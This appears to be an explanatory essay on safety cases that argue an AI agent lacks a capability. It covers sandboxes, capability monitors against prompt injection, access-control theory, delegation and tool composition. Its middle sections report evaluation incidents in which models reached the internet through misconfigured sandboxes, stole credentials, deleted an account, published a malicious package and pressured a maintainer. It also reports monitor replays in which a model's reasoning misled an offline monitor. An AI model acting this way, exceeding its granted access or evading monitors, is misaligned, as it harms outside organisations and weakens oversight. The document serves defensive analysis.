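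Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Anthropic states that Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. An administrator can change a setting so that the commands fail instead. In Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the agent may by default ask the user for permission to run an incompatible command outside the sandbox. Containment then depends on a person's judgement rather than a fixed rule, so the safety case needs evidence about how carefully people review such requests.

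These defaults are convenient for programmers, but they undermine an argument from absence. Evidence that the sandbox withstands escape attempts is of no use if the agent was running outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses sandboxing under "avoiding hazardous capabilities", which suits a sandbox that is working. Clymer and colleagues classify isolation as a form of control, which is more useful for a safety case because it draws attention to what happens when the sandbox is not working.

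OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that partially blocks outbound traffic. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. A planted instruction in a stored page may still distort ChatGPT's answer, but it cannot make the browser send private data to an attacker's website. The setting also disables some features entirely because OpenAI cannot give strong guarantees for them.

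But the guarantee for browsing does not cover every way data can leave. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that people with personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat, that it does not affect network access in the coding agent Codex, and that workplace administrators can leave other apps connected. OpenAI therefore does not guarantee that data cannot leak. A company that relied on this setting would need to inspect the connected apps and show that its staff do not use the exceptions.

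### Checking code before it runs

A type checker examines a program before it runs. In TACIT, the design by Odersky and colleagues, the compiler rejects any program that might write a secret to an ordinary file. Deleting the compiler after it has accepted a program would not give that program any new authority. The compiler also examines every path through the program, so it can enforce some of the rules about information leaks that Schneider proved a monitor cannot enforce.

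For an AI agent, however, the checking continues for as long as the agent runs. TACIT's agent writes a new program at each step, and the compiler must check each one. If the compiler crashes, the next program does not run. A flaw that makes the compiler accept unsafe code is more dangerous, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

Some checks before a run examine a barrier but block nothing themselves. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a gate outside the model with an analyser that searches the gate's rules for mistakes before deployment. In rules for a banking agent, the analyser found a permission that no agent could obtain because its conditions conflicted. Removing the analyser would not let any call through, but mistakes in the rules would be more likely to remain. Its results are evidence about the gate, but they cannot show that the operator was right to trust a particular source.

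### The capability monitor

An agent may need a tool at the start of a task and be safer without it later. Dongol (2026) formalises this case in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. A trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model carries out steps such as summarising, and every tool call and untrusted read must pass through a monitor.

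Dongol's "capability monitor" stores the set C of tools that the agent currently holds. It starts with a set C₀ and follows three rules:

- `Call to tool t: allow if t ∈ C, otherwise deny`
- `Trusted input v: C becomes C ∪ grantOn(v)`
- `Untrusted read: C becomes C \ revokeOnU`

A trusted input, such as a user's approval, adds the tools in the set `grantOn(v)`, and any untrusted read removes the tools in the fixed set `revokeOnU`.

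Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and it has tools for reading her inbox and fetching web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch an attacker's web address with the account number attached. If `revokeOnU` is empty, the monitor allows the fetch and the attacker receives the number. If `revokeOnU` contains the fetching tool, the agent loses that tool when it reads the email, and the monitor denies the call. This rule applies to every email, so the monitor does not need to detect that this one is malicious.

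Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence and proves a theorem about it. The theorem compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. For every plan, if the fence removes every tool that a planted instruction could call, and no trusted input gives one back, the attacker can learn only what the reference agent could also reveal about the user's data. Dongol checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

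The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, and that the model's choice of when to obey does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies. It covers what an attacker can learn from the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not from their timing or number. Among other conditions, the software must keep untrusted text from the model until the monitor has allowed the read, and a new session must erase everything the model retained from such text. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders does not count as a trusted source.

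The timing of the withdrawal matters. Dongol considers an agent that plans to read an email, read a secret, and remove its own sending tool at some point. If it removes the tool last, an instruction planted in the email can make the agent send out the secret. If it removes the tool between reading the email and reading the secret, the instruction can still make it send out anything sensitive that was in its memory from the start. Only removing the tool before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks.

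Meta proposes a similar switch in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). An agent may first browse the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. This resembles the middle position in Dongol's example, and it should be safe if the agent starts with nothing sensitive in memory.

A fence removes a tool even when the task needs it. For example, an agent that must reply to an email after reading it cannot do so without its sending tool. Dongol's security test does not detect this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the agent can still do its job. CaMeL takes a less drastic approach by tracking where each value came from. In the version Microsoft describes, any result influenced by untrusted data is also treated as untrusted, which works only if the original labels are correct.

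Withdrawing a tool later is riskier than withholding it from the start, because the agent has the tool until something removes it. The agent keeps the tool if the monitor fails to detect the agent reading untrusted text, and regains it if the user's next request restores it while an untrusted email from earlier is still in the model's context. The evidence therefore has to cover every way text can enter that context.

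### A model trained to refuse

Trained refusal differs from the other five mechanisms because the model has to recognise a harmful request. If it misjudges the request, it carries it out. Trained refusal also has no separate component that an inspector could examine or an engineer could test by crashing it. Suresh and Gao point out that the training works within the same reasoning process that an attacker tries to manipulate.

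InfoQ (2026) reports a test at Anthropic in which a phished employee gave Claude Code a plausible instruction to retrieve cloud credentials and send them outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from an authorised user, so the model had little reason to refuse. A rule that blocked outbound traffic would have stopped the transfer no matter who asked. The test involved one scenario and does not give a general miss rate, but it shows why a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks authority.

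A model's refusal is also poor evidence that it lacks a skill, since further training can often restore what refusal training suppressed. A developer that relies on refusal needs the same kind of evidence it would need for a monitor that judges meaning, including tests by people trying to deceive the model. The developer could instead argue that the model is trustworthy, but that is a different claim and harder to support.

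### One kind of safeguard or two?

Dongol's formal model supports the view that absence is only monitoring by a very simple monitor. If no input grants or removes tools, C never changes, and version A is just the case in which C₀ does not contain email. The monitor denies a call to email whether the company withdrew the tool a moment ago or never wrote it. In real software, too, a component often looks up the requested tool, finds no entry and returns an error. On this view, a safety case for a missing tool has to cover the usual questions about a monitor, such as whether every call passes through it and whether anyone can tamper with it.

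The opposing view is that the formal model leaves out the main difference between a missing tool and a monitored one by assuming that the monitor works and that nothing bypasses it. If the monitor fails or is bypassed, an attacker can use the tool it was refusing. If nobody installed the tool or issued a password for it, the attacker still has to supply both. Inspection can also establish that a tool is missing, while tests can only estimate how often a monitor that makes judgments is wrong.

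The safety engineering slogan "can't rather than don't" seems to favour this second view, but it distinguishes fixed devices from human vigilance. AIChE's *Can't Rather than Don't* illustrates it with punch presses. Warning signs failed to prevent the loss of thousands of fingers and hands, so Ford designed presses that start only when each worker pushes two buttons, one with each hand. According to the article, this makes the accident impossible, but the buttons are a working mechanism, and the danger could return if one of them stuck. Under the slogan's distinction, a gate or a sandbox belongs with the missing tool, and trained refusal belongs with the warning signs.

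Whether a mechanism judges content probably matters more to a safety case than whether it is classed as absence or monitoring. A fixed rule can support the claim that something never happens, provided the developer also shows that the rule covers every route and fails safe. The classification then matters little. Hendershot says much the same about a pressure vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, which engineers could call either inherently safer or passive.

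The deletion question is still useful because it can suggest a better design. If the company never wants version A to send email, it can keep the gate and also revoke the email tool's password. The mail server would then reject the tool's requests even if the gate broke. If the company wants to allow some emails, it can store the password in the gate instead of giving it to the assistant. *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar design that Anthropic uses for code repositories. An intermediate program checks that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of a project, then adds the login token that the repository requires. Deleting that program would leave the agent without a token, so it still couldn't change other branches.

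## Capabilities present by mistake

An argument from missing authority is usually based on a system's design, but the running system can differ from that design. The company may have designed version A of the office assistant without an email tool and reviewed the design carefully. But if the copy that staff use has some way to send a message, the claim that it cannot send customer data outside the company is false.

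Ordinary mistakes can give an assistant a capability it was meant to lack. The assistant may start from the wrong configuration file, perhaps one a developer used to test version B, and load the email tool. Someone may leave the mail server's password in a file the assistant can read. The network rules may block outgoing traffic from the assistant's own machine but not from a database server it can log in to. A tool from an outside supplier may do more than is documented. For example, a document converter might send every file to the supplier's servers.

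*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for software that runs agents under written permissions, lists this last problem among the main threats. Plugins and outside servers can give an agent more ways to act than its user expected, and a tool's description can contain hidden instructions. A tool's built-in limits can also be weaker than they look. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. An inspector who read only the list of limits would probably have underestimated what Claude could do with the tool.

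Watching an assistant work may not reveal that it was given a capability by mistake. An assistant with no reason to send email will leave a stray email tool unused, perhaps for months.

### Do agents use authority they don't need?

It is unclear how many deployed agents have authority that their operators meant to withhold. Sidik and Rokach's example of OpenClaw, which offered 15 tools to a session that used one, comes from real software, but it shows a permissive default rather than a mistake. Other measurements come from tests and address the different question of how often an agent unnecessarily chooses a powerful tool when it also has a weak one for the task.

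*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports such a test of eleven models. Most of them chose needlessly powerful tools at a noticeable rate, though a few, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, stayed below 10%. The rate rose substantially when tools failed, because many agents switched to a broader tool instead of trying another narrow one. *FORTIS* (2026) describes the same tendency in ordinary use, without any attacker. For example, a model handling several items tended to choose a tool with access to all of them, although it could have used a single-item tool repeatedly.

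Telling the model how much power each tool gives it helps only partly. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that with this information, the larger models prematurely chose an overly powerful tool half to two thirds less often. But most models mainly put off the choice until the standard tools had failed. An operator therefore cannot count on an agent to leave a forgotten tool alone, especially when its task is going badly.

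### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, grouped into three incidents, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Each of the six was a capture-the-flag exercise involving an environment from an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access,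 but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

Anthropic had also left off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The company notes that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained, so the configuration error removed the justification for leaving them off.

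The three incidents affected different organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one it was supposed to attack, because their names were nearly identical. Over four runs it took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, which removed it within an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. The model used credentials from one of these systems to enter a company's live database.
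- An unreleased research model broke into an outside company's system after its own target had shut down on schedule. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months when it began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the activity.

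In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command for ending it failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information. This brought the total to seven runs across the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as severe.

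The models reached the internet by three routes. Opus 4.7's environment had a direct connection. Mythos 5 gained access with credentials it found inside the exercise. The research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 went through the machines they were supposed to attack, which were connected to the internet. An inspector who tested only whether the agent's own machine could open an outside web page would have found the direct connection but probably missed the other two routes.

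Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06), and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. A thorough connection test could have found the open routes before the first run, whether or not a model ever used them.

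### The models' own part

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had ruled out internet access, so the models arguably had reason to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now faulted the models themselves for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

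The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet made a clear difference. With that statement, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

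Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access to the company's system, the model acted against the target in about 23% of replays, compared with 69% without the notice. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

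The research model's decision to stop was one of Anthropic's reasons for cautious optimism in July. But in replays from that point, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The exact percentages may not carry over to real runs, because the replays started partway through a run and a Claude model simulated the replies of outside systems in multi-turn replays.

Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A safety argument from an absent capability holds however the model reasons, as long as the capability really is absent. If the capability is present by mistake, the model's conduct may be the main safeguard against harm. In these incidents, the false statement in the prompt made it easier for the models to justify continuing.

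### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic also tested whether monitors that were not running at the time would have caught the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers block the use of Claude for cyberattacks. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it takes effect and notifies the model when it refuses one. An offline monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads transcripts afterwards, so it can flag problems but cannot block actions.

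| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Incident flagged, but only because the model described the harm |

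The cyber classifiers would have ended every run within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions described an attack exercise and a single flagged turn is enough to end a run. This shows that they would have prevented the harm, but not that they can distinguish a real attack from a simulated one. They would also have stopped nearly all the legitimate tests, which is why Anthropic does not use them in cyber evaluations.

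Auto mode did much worse on the research model than on the other two. Anthropic suggests that this run looked unusually like a regular exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. The figures in the table are not miss rates, because some of the actions were harmless and one refusal at the right moment may be enough. The model's response to a refusal also matters. In the replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. A recording without blocks could not have revealed this difference, as Ray proved for such tests in general. Anthropic ran too few of these replays to know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

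The offline monitor almost entirely missed the most serious case. It treated the activity as permitted because Mythos 5's written reasoning, which it could read, repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the research model's incident, which it flagged only because that model's reasoning described the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

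Anthropic also reports that the blocking monitors it built in August reliably catch these behaviours. It built them in response to the July incidents, so their success on those incidents is weaker evidence about how they would perform on a new one.

### Access granted on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but with a different cause. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

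In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

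Inspecting the network settings would not have prevented this, because the agents had internet access by design. A safety case for these tests would have had to rest on the claim that the agents would not misuse their access, or that a monitor would stop them if they tried, rather than on the claim that they had no access. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

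AISI nevertheless discovered the problem much sooner than Anthropic had. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The monitoring tracked network traffic, so it did not depend on whether the model described its surroundings as real or simulated. The alert still came too late to block the first actions.

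Like Anthropic, Meta connected a model to the internet by accident. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta disclosed the testing error and that the model went on to exploit a vulnerability at another company. The article quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to grouping the summer's incidents together but sees a lack of monitoring as their common failure. Better monitoring might well have limited the harm in all of them, but it would not have made the statement in Anthropic's prompt true. A safety case that relies on a capability being absent needs evidence of that absence.

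### Checking that a capability is absent

An inventory at load time can provide such evidence. The program that starts the agent lists every tool, credential and network connection present, compares this list with the one in the safety case, and does not start the agent if the two differ. For version A, this would catch version B's configuration being loaded by mistake. It would find a stray password only if the program searched every file that the assistant can read. Jin and colleagues similarly recommend requiring plugins and outside servers to register their capabilities, and checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions. However, a registered tool may do something that its supplier did not declare, as the document converter would.

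Connection tests can reveal unlisted routes. Before each run, a script tries to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and from every machine the agent can use, with every credential it might find. One successful connection shows that the agent has outside access, but failed attempts are evidence against access only through the routes that the script tried. To test the document converter, the company could give it a harmless file and record all the traffic that follows, although a single test would miss a converter that sends files only once a week.

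Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model should stop and report if it succeeds, and people should supervise closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. A capable model may well find escape routes that the evaluators overlooked. If it finds none, some may still exist, just as a model that fails a test of skill may still have the skill.

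These checks need repeating because configurations change and mistakes are common. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found several more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

Blocking outgoing connections by default limits the damage when someone forgets a setting. If a test environment allows them by default, a misunderstanding between two companies can leave it connected to the internet without anyone noticing. With connections blocked, the same misunderstanding leaves the test offline, so any task that needs the internet fails and somebody is likely to investigate. Anthropic now recommends that cyber evaluations have no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the interface through which the test software calls the model, and the access keys for that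 interface stay outside the environment.

AISI now requires a justification for each decision to grant internet access. It is also building finer network controls, because cutting the connection entirely would make its tests less realistic. Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

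Anthropic also now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If a configuration mistake leaves the model with a connection, the claim that it has no access is false and gives it a reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated. Under the recommended wording, the model should still not use the connection.

An instruction can become less effective during a long run, however. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With three of the model's own turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40%. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. An instruction at the start might work better than these figures suggest, since the model would read it before committing to a harmful plan, but the replays did not test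 this. In any case, an instruction doesn't remove any authority, so in a safety case it can support only a claim about trustworthiness.

Evaluators can also give a model fewer reasons to look for a forgotten route. Anthropic asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for other ways forward when their target is offline or the task is impossible. Providing a working way to quit also seems to help. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

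## Capabilities gained after the safety case was written

Version A of the office assistant may have no way to send customer data out on the day it is inspected, but gain one later. Someone may share a new folder with it, another program may pass it a password, or the assistant may write its own tool. A safety case that covers the coming year therefore has to list the assistant's current rights and also show that no sequence of steps the system allows would give it the right to send the data out.

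Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. In its classic form, the problem is to determine whether a program can ever obtain a particular right, given the rights everyone holds now and the rules for passing them on.

### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent a system's rights as a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it:

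`if own in (owner, file) then enter read into (friend, file)`

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that lacked it. The starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. Owners can usually grant their own rights to others, so nearly every matrix would count as unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for safety.

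They proved that no algorithm can determine for every protection system whether a right can leak. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the subject for the cell being read also holds one that represents the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old rights with new ones, and if the machine runs past the end of the tape, the command also creates a new subject. The right that represents the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every protection system whether a right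 can leak.

The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems, as Harrison and colleagues stress, or algorithms that cover restricted classes. They found one such class, in which every command performs a single operation. The shortest route to a leak then has at most `g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1` steps, where g is the number of kinds of right and |S| and |O| are the initial numbers of subjects and objects, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. But the restriction is unrealistic, because a program could not create a file and become its owner in one command. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its analysis of how hard this special case is, but neither affects the main theorem.

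Real computers have limited memory, so the question is answerable in principle, but this helps little in practice. Harrison and colleagues showed that the general problem probably takes exponential time even without commands that create anything.

### Take and grant

The take-grant model was a response to this negative result, according to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. It fixes the rules in advance and represents the system as a graph, with arrows for the rights that one subject or object has over another. There are four rules:

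- **Take.** A subject with the take right over something can copy any right that it holds.
- **Grant.** A subject with the grant right over something can give it any right of the subject's own.
- **Create.** A subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject can give up its own rights.

Imagine that the company also runs a workflow service, which finishes tasks that the assistant leaves incomplete. To do so, it can take any right the assistant holds. It can also send email through the mail gateway. The assistant has no rights over the service or the gateway:

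`workflow service —take→ assistant`

`workflow service —send→ mail gateway`

The assistant seems unable to gain anything here, since the only arrow between the two programs points towards it. Yet four steps give it the right to send email:

| Step | Action | New right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant creates a folder | The assistant can take from the folder and grant to it |
| 2 | The workflow service takes a right from the assistant | The service can grant to the folder |
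| 3 | The service grants its sending right to the folder | The folder holds the sending right |
| 4 | The assistant takes that right from the folder | The assistant can send email |

In practice, this could mean that the service saves the mail password in the assistant's folder and the assistant reads it there.

When two subjects cooperate, rights can flow along a take or grant arrow in either direction. Objects cannot act, so a path through them can carry rights only if its arrows form certain patterns. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives the exact conditions under which rights can flow. An algorithm can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects may create any number of new objects. If the company deletes the take arrow in the example, the assistant can never obtain the sending right under these rules.

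The company might not need to delete it. Snyder separates sharing, in which everyone may cooperate, from theft, in which no original holder of a right grants it to anyone. The assistant cannot steal the sending right, because the workflow service has to grant it in step 3. If the service is short, fixed code that never saves its password, the company can treat it as trusted and leave it out of the analysis. If the service is an AI agent that reads incoming mail, a planted instruction could make it carry out its two steps. If the take arrow were reversed, the assistant could copy the sending right in one step, without any action by the service.

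Because its rules are simple, the test may report a danger that does not exist. Under these rules, a program that can take one right from another program can take all of them, whereas real systems often allow finer distinctions. The test also tracks rights, while version A's claim is about data. Bishop adds four rules for information that moves without any transfer of rights. In one, a program reads something and writes it where somebody else can see it, much as the calendar service sent the assistant's text to outside guests. A safety case for version A has to exclude these flows too.

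### Agents that write their own tools

Both models assume a fixed list of commands, and Rushby's condition likewise covers sequences of operations from a fixed set. An agent that can write or install tools might extend the list. David and colleagues show that the obvious precaution, examining each tool before the agent may use it, cannot be perfect.

Say that the operator forbids deleting files. The ideal checker would read the code of any tool and always determine correctly whether the tool would attempt a deletion on some input. David and colleagues show that such a checker could also solve the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary program eventually stops:

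1. Choose any program M and any input x.
2. Write a tool that ignores its own input, runs M on x, and deletes a file if M stops.
3. This tool is free of forbidden effects exactly if M never stops on x.
4. The checker's verdict on the tool would therefore reveal whether M stops.

No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so the ideal checker cannot exist. The argument applies whenever tools can be arbitrary programs and the operator forbids at least one effect they could attempt.

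A checker can still be sound, meaning it never approves a harmful tool, if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. The compiler in TACIT works this way. Most tools that agents write are probably short and ordinary, so a cautious checker might approve many of them. However, David and colleagues point out that a tool with no forbidden effects may still break other rules, for example by contacting the wrong target or exceeding a budget.

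A better solution is to run every new tool inside a boundary that lacks the forbidden authority, so the operator does not have to predict what the tool will try. David and colleagues recommend sandboxes in which every effect still passes through the monitor, so that their enforcement theorem covers new tools as well as old ones. For version A, the boundary would be a sandbox with no network access and no credentials, connected to the outside only through the operations already on the inspector's list. A new tool could use these operations in a new order, which the original argument already allows for, but it could not add to them. A tool that could load code into the operating system's kernel or control hardware directly would escape the boundary.

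*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this principle to agents that write tools, start other processes and save copies of themselves. Such an agent may change what it can ask for without changing what it is authorised to affect. Each request from a new tool must pass the same checks as before, and a child process cannot receive more authority than its parent. Restoring an old copy does not bring back rights revoked since it was saved. In the main evaluation, Zhang reports rates of 0 out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals. Zhang does not claim that the design provides a kernel-grade sandbox, and some outside tool servers run as ordinary programs on the host machine, so they need separate confinement.

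A confined agent can also become more skilled. For example, the assistant might write itself a program that makes it much better at hiding data in meeting times. If the safety case had dismissed that channel because the assistant was not skilled enough to use it, the argument would no longer hold.

### Authority that outlasts its task

An agent may receive a permission for good reason and keep it too long. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that adds a timeout option to one file and briefly needs to edit a second. If the agent can still edit the second file after finishing that part of the task, it has lingering authority.

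Santos-Grueiro's system, Portico, gives the agent a temporary handle for the second file and cancels it when the tests pass. The signal must come from a trusted source, such as the test program or an authorised person, so the agent cannot extend its access by writing that it is still working. To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them.

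| Attempt after the subtask had ended | Allowed without revocation | Allowed with Portico |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file again | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Write to a file with the old handle | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Change a file, alter version control or send data over the network, by a live model told to reuse its access | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

These results confirm that revocation works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents would misuse leftover authority in ordinary work. In tests on real code repositories, the agent completed all 42 tasks without revocation but only 31 with Portico. Some tasks failed because access ended too early and the agent had no approved way to get it back.

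Withdrawing access does not erase what the assistant has already read. If it opened a customer list while it had permission, the list may remain in its context after the permission ends. For version A, the company also needs to record what ends each temporary grant. If the company gives the assistant an email tool to send one newsletter and nobody removes the tool afterwards, the claim in the safety case stays false.

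### Authority gained through other agents

An agent can also gain authority by asking another agent for help. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test scenario in which an employee's assistant can look up only a public directory, while a specialist agent can read full personnel records. The assistant passes a request to the specialist, which returns ordinary text that may include private fields. The assistant's permissions never change, but its authority grows when somebody connects it to a specialist that may disclose too much.

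Chains of delegation between AI agents are hard to inspect in advance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that one agent may divide a task among several others, which may delegate parts of it again, and that the sequence of tool calls emerges only as the models run. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lists three ways delegation can go wrong: a worker agent may have access to a channel that can leak data, create a helper with more tools than its own, or keep a working access token after the user has cancelled the task.

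The usual remedy is a rule that each delegation can only narrow authority. In *DelegateGuard*, a user's request produces an initial grant, later grants can only remove rights from it, and revoking a grant also revokes all those derived from it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets similar goals and adds that every privileged action should be traceable to a chain of delegations. Under such a rule, the personnel specialist would have only the rights of the employee who asked when answering the assistant, so it could not read private fields.

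David and colleagues support the rule by proving that if one contract is at least as strict as another in every respect, any run that obeys the stricter contract also obeys the looser one. But the theorem covers only one run at a time. If a main agent with a budget of 10,000 requests gives two helpers a budget of 10,000 each, both helpers can obey their contracts while together making 20,000 requests. Limits on combined use need a single counter that all the agents share.

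How finely organisations can divide authority is disputed. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that no organisation rewrites its access policies for every support ticket. Instead, agents share broad permissions, and a written record assigns certain resources to each. The platform will not stop an agent from acting on a resource assigned to another, so a safety case cannot use the assignment to show that the agent is unable to do so. Software that issues a grant for each task, as Portico does, might make finer limits practical. But someone has to write the rules for each kind of task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how much work this takes.

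### Harmless tools that combine

Two tools can each pass inspection and still be dangerous together. In an example from *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a user installs a research assistant that can only read files and a helper that can only use the network. A policy meant to prevent leaks forbids any single package from doing both. Each package complies, but an agent with both installed can read a file and send it over the network.

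Two capabilities that are harmless alone can together produce a forbidden third. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this is the smallest case in which harmless capabilities combine to become unsafe. An analysis that considers only what each capability leads to by itself will miss the danger.

Certifying agents one by one doesn't solve the problem either, according to a proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026). For example, agents A1 and B1 might each hold half of one password, and A2 and B2 might each hold half of another. The pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 are safe because neither has a complete password. Approving every safe pair requires certifying all four agents, but that also approves A1 with B1, who can log in together.

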